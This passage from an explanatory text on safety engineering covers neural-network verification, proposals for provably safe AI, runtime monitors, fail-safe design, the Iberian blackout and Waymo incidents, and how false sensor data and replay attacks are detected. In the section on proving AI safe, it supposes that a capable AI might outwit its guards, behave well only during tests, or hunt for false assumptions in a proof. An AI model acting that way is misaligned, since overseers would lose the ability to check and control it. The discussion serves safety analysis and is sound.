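The proofs about seL4 and CompCert cover programs whose rules people wrote. A neural network has no written rule for each case. It calculates its output through layers of simple units called neurons, using parameters, which are numbers learned from examples. In the most common design, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't.

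Splitting a network's input range can make a proof possible when a simpler calculation is too loose. Suppose a network takes an input *x* between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs *x* when *x* is positive, another outputs −*x* when *x* is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and an engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high. If the engineer splits the range at zero, one neuron outputs zero in each half, so the sum is at most 1.

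Each neuron can double the number of cases to check, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good tools avoid most of this work by calculating bounds that hold for many cases at once and splitting them into smaller groups only where the bounds are too loose.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test for these methods. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the huge table of manoeuvres in an early version. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, and scores five possible turns. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, such as whether a network would leave the aircraft on course when another was close and straight ahead. They proved many of them, found a violation of at least one, and could not finish some checks after many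 hours.

Each of those properties concerns a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters between two aircraft and found some in which the networks' advice led to a collision, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line. The networks were an early prototype, so this does not show that the system in use is unsafe. But proving every property on a list is not enough if the list leaves out the system's purpose, which here is to avoid collisions.

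In the main track of the 2026 round of an annual competition for neural network verification tools, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property being checked in 1,982 of them and found an input that broke it in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The same tool had won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

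The 94% applies only to a selected set of problems, so it doesn't measure the share of useful properties that a tool can prove. Participants chose the problems by vote, the winning team had proposed several of the sets, and each problem had to fit a time limit. Many of the problems also test only whether small changes to one particular picture could change its label. A proof that they can't doesn't show that the original label was right, and nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian.

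The size of network that tools can handle depends on the question:

- The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. There are only 18 problems for it, some of which allow a single pixel to change. It has been in the competition since 2022, so the upper limit on size has not clearly moved.
- In the set devoted to vision transformers, relatives of the networks behind language models, the networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Large language models often have hundreds of billions.
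- One set asks whether a small drone's controller would keep it stable over a whole range of positions and speeds. The network has 275 parameters, and part of it is another network trained to imitate how the drone moves.

The last of the three is closest to what a designer of control systems needs, and it uses by far the smallest network. Its proof also depends on how well the imitation matches a real drone.

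Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One set of such networks labelled about 42% of pictures correctly in a test with 200 categories, and tools could prove resistance to small changes in the picture for only about 28%. That is far too low for a car that has to recognise pedestrians.

The tools also give incorrect answers. The winner gave one in the main track, and two other tools gave 94 and 58, although these counts include answers that lacked a required example. Rounding also causes errors, as it did in the Patriot's clock. Many tools analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the computer running it rounds numbers, so a result very close to a limit can change from one machine to another.

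### The proposal to prove AI safe

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proofs are the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. They reason that a very capable AI might outwit its guards or behave well only during tests, but it can't do what is mathematically impossible. They suggest that AI systems should write programs along with proofs of safety, that people should check the proofs with simple software, and that computers should run only programs with valid proofs.

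*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a more detailed plan. It requires a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet the specification according to the model. For the village tank, the three assumptions would be the model, the rule about the rim would be the specification, and the verifier would supply the proof. Where certainty isn't possible, the plan would accept a proven limit on the probability of harm.

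Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs work well for software because a program is already a mathematical object, which the physical world is not. To prove that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone, for example, researchers would need a far more accurate model of the human body than any that exists, and detailed data on the people who might be exposed. Harm is also hard to define, and no one has a rule for "nobody comes to harm" that is as clear as "the level stays below the rim".

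A capable AI could make false assumptions in a proof more dangerous. An assumption can fail by accident, as when grit gets into a valve, but an AI trying to get around its limits might deliberately search for one that is false. As an AI gets better at finding proofs, it may also get better at finding gaps in the model that a proof relies on.

Supporters reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if its assumptions are cautious. For the tank, the engineer could assume that a shut valve leaks enough to raise the level by up to 0.1 centimetres a minute, and prove that the tank won't overflow within nine hours of the valve closing. This guarantee is weaker, but it holds whether the valve is clean or gritty, and nine hours is long enough for someone to inspect the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to compare the model with what actually happens and switch to a safe state when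 the two differ. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this approach for limited tasks such as running an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models.

These replies are convincing for machines whose dangers engineers can describe in measurable quantities, such as a water level or a helicopter's position. They are much less convincing for an AI that talks to people or does research, because its effects depend on what people do with its answers. A formal model that included every possible reaction would probably rule out every useful answer. There is also no safe state to switch to once somebody has read harmful information.

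The claim that proof is the only reliable way is therefore too strong, at least for now. The HACMS tests support a narrower version, in which engineers prove that an untrusted program can't escape its compartment. Such a proof doesn't require a model of human behaviour, but it depends on sound hardware and can't control what people do with the program's output.

### Proofs written by AI

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on AI that can write proofs, and progress has been fast. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% in Lean, where the writer has to supply more of the steps. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about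 a year. Most of the tasks were short, and newer models would probably do better.

Writing proofs is an unusually good task for an unreliable AI, because a proof checker rejects any invalid step. Nobody has to trust the AI, provided that the checker is sound and no one has tampered with it. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years of work, much of which AI could in principle do.

Reducing the effort a proof takes would still not make everything provable. If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, a method that needs a tenth of the effort lets a team with the same resources cover a specification only about three times as long. AI also helps less with deciding what to prove, and Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications themselves. If the AI writes those as well, it may produce one that is easy to satisfy but worthless, like the check in Chapar that was always true. A person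 still has to read the specification and compare it with the real valve.

In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported that Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan then ran more than 100 million random tests on the new version. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but found one in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash a part of the new version that nobody had verified.

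AI can also write verification tools. The runner-up in the 2026 neural-network competition was a verifier that Bak and a colleague produced with Claude in two months. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers from it in the main track. That is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the tool is correct, because a competition can't reveal every bug. In the long term, the organisers want to require every tool to supply a proof with each claim that a network is safe, so that a separate, simpler program can check the proof.

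## Fail-safe design in tests and in service

The proof that the village tank can't overflow no longer held once grit got into the valve, although the code and the reasoning were sound. Engineers know that some of their assumptions will turn out wrong, so they add devices that limit the damage when a controller gives a wrong command. A device with little or no software has few ways to fail along with the controller, but it can usually do only one simple thing.

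### From overflow pipes to watchdog timers

An overflow pipe just below the rim of the village tank prevents all three floods if it can carry the full inflow. It has no software, and it works the same way whether the cause of the flood is a bug, a stuck float or an intruder. The overflow needs somewhere harmless to go, which is easy to arrange for water and much harder for petrol.

A relief valve limits pressure with a spring that holds the valve shut until the pressure pushes harder than the spring. With a 1,000-newton spring and an opening of 10 square centimetres, the valve opens at 1,000,000 newtons per square metre, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The valve can rust shut, or stick open as one did at Three Mile Island. It also has to work without the controller. At Natanz, software operated the valves that released excess pressure, so Stuxnet could keep them shut.

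An interlock can be almost as simple. An electromagnet could hold open a spring-loaded inlet valve in the village tank, and a switch on a second float near the rim could cut the magnet's power. A broken wire would also shut the valve, so somebody would notice the fault. If the switch instead had to send a "stop" signal, a broken wire would leave the tank unprotected with no sign of trouble.

An interlock enforces only the condition its designer chose. An interlock on a water valve, for example, can't free the valve if it jams or help a village whose tank has run dry. People also bypass interlocks or, as with the Therac-25, leave most of them out. A technician who needs to watch a factory robot move may tape down the switch on its safety gate. Some factories prevent this with a single key that must be in the control panel for the robot to run and in the gate's lock for the gate to open.

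A watchdog timer guards against a program that stops running. It counts down from perhaps three seconds, preferably on a separate circuit, and the program resets it on every pass. If the program hangs, the timer reaches zero and restarts the computer or cuts the power to the valve. At 2 centimetres a minute, the level in the village tank rises only 0.1 centimetres in those three seconds.

A watchdog's counter must be reset only when the main program is doing its essential work, because a separate routine may keep resetting it after the main program has hung. A watchdog on FirstEnergy's alarm program in 2003 might have caught the endless loop within seconds, although a restart helps only if the program doesn't stall again on the same data. None of the village tank's three overflows would have set off a watchdog, because the program was running normally each time. A program altered by an intruder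 can also reset the counter, so a watchdog may not detect the tampering.

### Choosing when to trip

A separate protective system can stop a process that a running controller has taken too far, but it has to act early, because stopping takes time. Take a larger tank, 10 metres deep, that fills at 0.1 metres a minute. Its emergency valve needs 5 minutes to close, and the protective system's own sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres either way. The designer works backwards from the rim:

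- The designer assumes that water flows in at the full rate until the valve has closed. That adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 metres.
- The sensor may read 0.1 metres too low.
- The system therefore has to trip at a reading of 10 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 9.4 metres.

In the worst case, the true level is 9.5 metres at the trip, and the water reaches the rim just as the valve shuts.

If the inflow increased without the designer's knowledge by a factor of 1.64, as at Buncefield, the water would rise 0.82 metres while the valve closed, reaching 10.32 metres. Even with a perfectly accurate sensor, it would reach 10.22 metres. In both cases the tank would overflow, although the protective system worked as its designer intended.

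The assumption of full inflow leaves some safety margin. If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, half as much water would enter, and the level would stop at 9.91 metres despite the faster filling. But many valves pass most of the flow until they are nearly shut, so a designer can't count on that margin.

A lower trip level would give more protection but leave less usable space in the tank. Suppose the ordinary controller has an equally accurate sensor and an equally slow valve. If it starts closing the valve at a reading of 8.7 metres, the true level may be 8.8, the water may rise to 9.3, and the protective sensor may read 9.4 and trip. The ordinary controller therefore has to start closing the valve below 8.7 metres, which leaves the top 70 centimetres of the tank empty in normal use.

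False trips also cost production, and restarting a chemical plant is often riskier than running it steadily. Staff who have seen many false trips may switch the system off. Extra sensors can help, depending on how the designer combines them. Suppose each sensor causes one false trip a year, takes a day to repair after it does, and misses 1 real overfill in 100. If the sensors fail independently, the results are:

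| What it takes to trip | False trips | Missed overfills |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1 a year | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two sensors | 2 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in about 180 years | 1 in 50 |
| Any two of three sensors | 1 in about 60 years | 1 in 3,400 |

Requiring two of three is a good compromise, which is why it is popular in industry. The figures would be much worse if there were a shared design error or if an intruder could reprogram the protective system, as happened at the Saudi plant attacked with Triton.

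### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

A fixed trip level suits a tank because only one quantity matters, but whether an aircraft can still avoid the ground depends on its height, speed and dive angle. If a jet flying at 200 metres a second pulls out of a dive along a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres, it loses 1,000 × (1 − cosine of the dive angle) metres of height. That is about 130 metres from a 30-degree dive and 500 metres from a 60-degree dive. A single minimum height would be too low for steep dives or needlessly high for shallow ones.

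Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general solution in 2001 called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller does the normal work. A much simpler one, which engineers can check thoroughly, stands by. A runtime monitor decides between them many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the system by the next check.
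3. It calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the system within its limits from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The system therefore switches to the simple controller before anything has gone wrong, at the last moment when recovery is still certain. In the 10-metre tank, that controller can only close the valve, and the water rises another 0.5 metres as it does so. It can recover from any level up to 9.5 metres, so the trip level is a basic form of Simplex.

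Sha's aviation example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control program has a simpler backup based on the older 747. He also illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated program sorts a list and passes it to a slow, simple one, which needs only one pass to confirm that the list is in order and sorts it itself if it isn't.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the condition for taking over in mathematical form. Let *h* be the margin to the nearest limit, such as the height above a permitted floor. From the present state *x*, a computer simulates the backup manoeuvre for *T* seconds and calculates

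*h*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) = the smaller of (the lowest *h* during the manoeuvre) and (*h*<sub>b</sub> at its end)

Here *h*<sub>b</sub> is positive or zero in a smaller set of states where the backup can hold the aircraft indefinitely, such as steady level flight. As long as *h*<sub>I</sub> is not negative, the backup can keep the aircraft safe. Singletary and colleagues also avoid an abrupt switch by mixing the two commands:

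command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, *λ* is 0 and the pilot notices nothing. As the margin shrinks, *λ* rises towards 1. With *λ* at 0.4, a pilot command of 10 degrees a second nose-down and a backup command of 5 degrees a second nose-up combine to lower the nose at 4 degrees a second.

Simplex can contain almost any error in the complex controller, including one that an intruder put there, if the controller can't interfere with the monitor or the backup. It can't correct a false reading that the monitor also uses, an inaccurate model of the aircraft, or a wrongly set limit. A monitor that can take over can also cause an accident by itself. When the Qantas A330 pitched down in 2008, functions meant to prevent a stall were acting on false data.

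### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighters has the best service record of any design of this kind. It compares an F-16's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts without the pilot because pilots sometimes lose track of which way is up or black out in hard turns, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

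The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because its count is more recent. One of the pilots saved was a student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. In the cockpit recording, his instructor shouts at him to recover, and then the system pulls the aircraft up.

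Some of these pilots might have recovered without help, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive almost certainly would not have. The counts are less useful for estimating how often the system fails, because they leave out crashes that it should have prevented. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

Air Combat Command reports that the tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The formula for failure-free test runs gives 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 situations like those tested. The testers chose those situations, so an unusual attitude or an error in the terrain map could still make it fail.

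False alarms were the main obstacle. The F-16 had received six warning systems before Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They often went off too early, and pilots ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate per flight hour didn't change.

The designers therefore had to find out how late the system could act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes their measure, the time left before even an immediate pull-up would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a later intervention isn't a nuisance. For a jet losing 100 metres of height a second, this leaves a reserve of at most 150 metres.

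Evidence about unnecessary pull-ups in service is mostly anecdotal. A test pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation blog, found that they were rare, happened mostly when flying close to other aircraft or diving steeply, and were easy to cancel. But letting pilots cancel pull-ups also reduces the protection. In earlier tests, an aircraft lost hundreds of feet of height because the pilot overrode the system for 0.3 seconds, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The pilots had insisted on final authority over their aircraft, and the test team concluded that that authority made them less safe.

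### Monitors around learned controllers

Auto GCAS supervises a pilot, and engineers would like to supervise neural networks the same way, since they mostly can't prove that the networks' behaviour is safe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control (2023)* calls runtime monitoring the most likely way to certify neural network controllers in the near term. It adds that neither Auto GCAS nor a related system for avoiding other aircraft uses machine learning.

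Singletary and colleagues tested their system on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. On five flights covering 14 scenarios, a pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, height and position, and the aircraft stayed within them every time. This is good evidence that the method works on a full-sized jet, with delays and wind that a simulation might have left out. But a person was flying, and a learned controller might give stranger commands than a test pilot would think of, or give them much faster.

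AI programs had already flown the same aircraft in 2023, in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the AI, but a backup that is never used provides no evidence that it would work. Singletary and colleagues cite successful work on a monitor for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, where stopping is usually safe.

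Monitors also need a precisely defined limit. "Stay above 500 metres" is easy to check, but "don't hit a pedestrian" requires the monitor to recognise pedestrians. If it uses the same learned software for that as the main controller, it will miss the same pedestrians the controller misses.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, safety devices on generators helped to cut off power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. *ENTSO-E's Expert Panel Final Report (2026)*, from the European association of grid operators, attributes the blackout to excessive voltage and calls it the first of its kind. High voltage can destroy a generator's equipment, so the generator's safe state is to be disconnected from the grid.

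Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose for everyone still connected. The lines also carried less electricity, which raised the voltage further.

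Two spells of oscillation had disturbed the grid in the half hour before. The operators calmed them with measures that also raised the voltage. Then the plants went quickly:

- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, removing 355 megawatts of generation.
- At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing another 727.
- Over the next two seconds, plants in several provinces disconnected, removing another 928.
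- By 12:33:24, the last link to the rest of Europe had gone and the grid had collapsed.

A small example shows why the cascade didn't stop. Suppose five plants are set to disconnect at 420, 422, 424, 426 and 428 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. If the voltage drifts up to 420, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 423. The second then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 426 and disconnects two more, and then the last disconnects too. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 1 kilovolt, the cascade would end after the first plant. A cascade continues as long as each disconnection raises the voltage enough to disconnect the next plant.

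Spain's rules left little room between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main grid, compared with 420 under the usual European standard, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440. False trips harmed everyone on the grid, as some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted or did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

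The evidence doesn't show that every plant disconnected to protect itself. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish what caused most of the disconnections in the 928-megawatt group. Large conventional power stations often absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

Both countries' automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Their designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency and is remedied by disconnecting customers. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can make high voltage worse.

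Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had to switch these by hand, and had taken some out of service minutes earlier while the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends that the reactors switch automatically, that solar and wind plants respond to the voltage, and that operators check the plants' protective settings. Staying connected for longer puts a plant's equipment at some risk. The plant's owner pays for a burnt-out inverter but only a tiny part of the cost of a blackout, so plants will probably disconnect too often if owners choose the settings.

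### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They sometimes also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

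A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If 60 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Waymo could plan its staffing assuming that cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. This is a common-cause failure, even though nothing in the cars has broken.

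Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The city gives a worse account in *SFMTA's Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026)*, which lists 42 reported incidents with robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on the way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The hotline was the backup for stopped cars, but it failed at the same time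 as the cars' other source of help.

SFMTA concedes that its records can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also thinks the records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. The ambulance incident is stronger evidence than the totals because dispatch records give the times.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars followed their instructions, but the designers chose instructions that made a car wait in traffic for an answer that might not come. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars send fewer requests, and has an alarm for a sudden rise in requests. These changes address power cuts, but an earthquake that damaged roads and the mobile phone network could trigger different requests that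 nobody would be able to answer.

In both cities and power grids, a safe state for one machine can be unsafe for the whole system when others need that machine to keep working and one event stops many machines together. The danger is much greater if each stop makes another more likely, as happened in Spain. One Waymo car waiting at one junction would have been a minor nuisance, and the Polish grid could safely lose 30 small wind and solar farms because the rest of the system could replace them. A designer can look for the problem by asking what would happen if every unit took its safe action within the same minute. Choosing a different action is not always safer, as Cruise's rule of pulling over showed, so the solution may be to limit how many units depend on the same help.

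### Handing control to a person

Designers often plan for a person to take over when a machine reaches the limit of what it can do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this plan is weak. Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask those people to check the machine and handle whatever could not be automated. Without regular practice, operators lose the skill they need, and the cases left to them are the hardest. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

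In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor an automatic system. Volunteers without pilot training did two flying tasks by hand on a computer while the system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to notice when the system missed a fault. For some, it corrected a constant share of faults, either about 88% or about 56%. For the others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

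People with the steady system detected about 33% of its failures, while those whose system kept changing detected 82%. In a second experiment, people who had no other tasks monitored the automatic system about as well as they did the job by hand. Lack of attention therefore seems a better explanation than lack of ability. Each session lasted only half an hour, and the system failed often. Someone watching a robotaxi that makes one serious mistake in months would probably do worse.

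Some evidence that people lose skill when they use automation comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a difference in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying for anyone who relies on people to take over from automation, because the drop appeared within months.

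Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish supervision, in which a person may interrupt a machine, from approval, in which the machine can't proceed without permission. The accidents suggest that each has a weakness. The Uber operator in Tempe was supervising and had stopped watching the road. Waymo's remote staff had to approve each crossing, so a car could not cross if they weren't paying attention, but the cars blocked streets while they waited. Approval works best where waiting is safe and the staff can handle requests from all the machines at once.

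The time available to respond matters just as much. The operator of a slowly filling tank may have time to drive to the site, but Boeing counted on pilots to counter a faulty MCAS command within seconds.

Auto GCAS reverses the usual division of work between people and automation. The pilot does the everyday flying and so stays in practice, while the system takes over only in rare emergencies that leave no time to think. This suits a fighter because pilots want to fly it themselves anyway. A power grid needs automatic control every second, so its operators can practise emergencies only in drills and simulators.

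## Detecting tampering: theoretical limits and laboratory tests

A protective system or an operator can respond to tampering only if something reveals it. Suppose the water in the village tank is dangerously high and its three floats read 289, 290 and 291 centimetres. If an intruder subtracts 90 from one reading, it disagrees with the other two, just as a faulty sensor's would. If he subtracts 90 from the first two, the readings become 199, 200 and 291, and a controller that follows the majority rejects the only true one. If he subtracts 90 from all three, they become 199, 200 and 201, and comparing them does not reveal the tampering.

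The tank has a safe state, so its controller could close the valve whenever the floats disagree. An intruder would then have to falsify all three floats to cause a flood, but could cut off the village's water by falsifying just one. A fail-operational system can't stop whenever its sensors disagree, so it has to identify the true readings.

### False readings that fit the model

Most plants have sensors that measure different things, and a computer uses a model to check whether their readings agree. Suppose a pipe joins two tanks, A and B. Each tank has a float that measures its level, and a gauge on the pipe measures the difference between the two levels. With 200 centimetres in A and 150 in B, the three instruments read 200, 150 and 50. If an intruder changes A's reading to 160, the mismatch reveals the change, because 160 − 150 is not 50. If he also changes the gauge's reading to 10, all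 three readings are consistent with A holding 160 centimetres.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove a general form of this, which they first presented in 2009. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network from its meters, using the model

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of unknown quantities, *z* the list of readings and *e* the meters' errors. *H* is a matrix (a table of numbers) that describes how each reading depends on each unknown. The computer finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, *z* − *Hx̂*, is too large.

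Suppose an intruder adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of errors he would like the control centre to believe:

1. The best-fit method is linear, so adding *Hc* to the readings adds exactly *c* to the estimate, which becomes *x̂* + *c*.
2. The new mismatch is (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*).
3. The *Hc* terms cancel and leave *z* − *Hx̂*, the same mismatch as before.

A stricter alarm threshold doesn't help, because the false readings would trigger the alarm only if the true ones did too. With three floats on one tank, *H* is a column of three ones, so *Hc* shifts every reading by the same amount.

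The intruder has to know how the grid is connected, which changes frequently with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has this information. He also has to alter the right meters, many of which are in protected substations, or change their readings on the way to the control centre. But he may need to alter only a few, since Liu, Ning and Reiter could usually plant a chosen error in one quantity by altering ten of the 1,122 meters in simulations of a test grid.

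The researchers showed mathematically that the usual check can't detect this kind of falsification, but they didn't show that an intruder could use it to black out a city. They ran their tests in simulation and with a simplified linear model, which becomes less accurate for large grids. They also point out that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the harm depends on what people do with the false estimate.

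### Protecting some of the sensors

Securing certain sensors removes this blind spot. In the example with two tanks, securing both floats is enough, because any false state would change at least one float's reading. Securing one float and the gauge also works, but securing only the gauge doesn't, because the intruder can lower both floats' readings by the same amount. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, a reply to the 2009 result, proves that in the linear grid model, protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. A set of basic measurements contains just enough independent readings to determine the whole state.

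A large grid would need hundreds of protected meters, so researchers have also looked for ways to decide which to secure first. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) proposes a fast method for choosing these meters and deciding where to add secure sensors.

However, "protected" is a strong assumption. In *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) criticise earlier work for assuming that some meters can be absolutely secure. They assume instead that a meter's security depends on how much the owner spends on it, and look for the cheapest adequate defence. Encryption can't protect a reading if someone deceives the sensor itself. Bulusu describes an attack on drones in which a sound of the right pitch makes a gyroscope vibrate and report false rotation, which the drone's computer then receives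 over a secure connection.

### The limit of half the sensors

A controller that doesn't know which sensors to trust can still recover the true state if few enough of them are false. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) prove in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that the number must be less than half. Suppose four floats read 200, 200, 290 and 290. Either pair could be false, and no calculation can tell which. With a fifth float, the controller can tolerate two false ones.

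In the previous example, where computers exchanged messages, it took four computers in total to tolerate one faulty one. Three floats are enough to tolerate one that gives a false reading, because a single controller reads them all directly, so a float can't send different readings to different receivers.

Having more than half the sensors intact isn't always enough to correct false readings. Fawzi and colleagues showed that the controller can correct any *q* false sensors if and only if, for every two different states the plant could be in, more than 2*q* sensors would give different true readings at some point during the observation period. If only 2*q* sensors distinguished two states, an intruder could make half of them report one state while the other half reported the other. The controller couldn't tell which state was real, because each would be consistent with *q* false sensors.

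Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems reach the maximum, in the sense that a system with randomly chosen numbers would reach it with certainty. Real plants are not random, though, and may fall short of it. For example, two unconnected tanks with three floats each have six sensors, so the limit is two false ones. But only three floats respond to the level in tank A, so two false floats there are already too many. If a pipe joins the tanks, A's level gradually affects B's, and B's floats can help to expose a false reading in A. In theory, the plant can then tolerate any two false floats, but this part of the theory leaves out sensor noise, which could easily hide such a slow effect.

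The theory also assumes an accurate linear model and an intruder who tampers with the same sensors throughout. It is also hard to find how many false sensors a particular plant can tolerate, because the obvious method checks every possible group of sensors, and 20 sensors form about a million groups. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster way to recover the state, but it may correct for fewer false sensors than the ideal method.

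### Replayed recordings

An attacker needs detailed knowledge of the plant to construct false readings that fit the model, but much less to replay genuine ones, as Stuxnet did. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, what they can read and what they can change. For a replay, the attacker needs wide access to the sensors but has to know little more than that the plant is running steadily. Sinopoli, in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, compares this to burglars who record a security camera's video and play it back while they work.

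An ordinary detector predicts each reading and raises an alarm if its prediction errors are unusually large. A replayed recording from a steady period has the same average, noise and links between sensors as live readings. The prediction depends partly on earlier readings, so it can soon adjust to the recording. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, explains that if the gap between the prediction and the recording shrinks with time, the detector ends up raising alarms no more often than it does when nothing is wrong. If the gap grows, the detector will almost certainly catch the replay.

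In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random change, now called a physical watermark, to every command. For example, a controller that wants a valve half open might command 51%, then 49%, then 50.5%. The flow should follow these changes. If an attacker replays recorded flow readings, they will reflect earlier random changes instead of the current ones.

The size of the changes determines how quickly a replay shows up. Suppose the ordinary noise in a flow reading has a variance of 1, and the random changes add a variance of *s*. The controller knows what changes it made, so with live readings its prediction error still has a variance of 1. During a replay, the readings contain old changes and the prediction contains new ones. The two are unrelated, so the variance rises to 1 + 2*s*:

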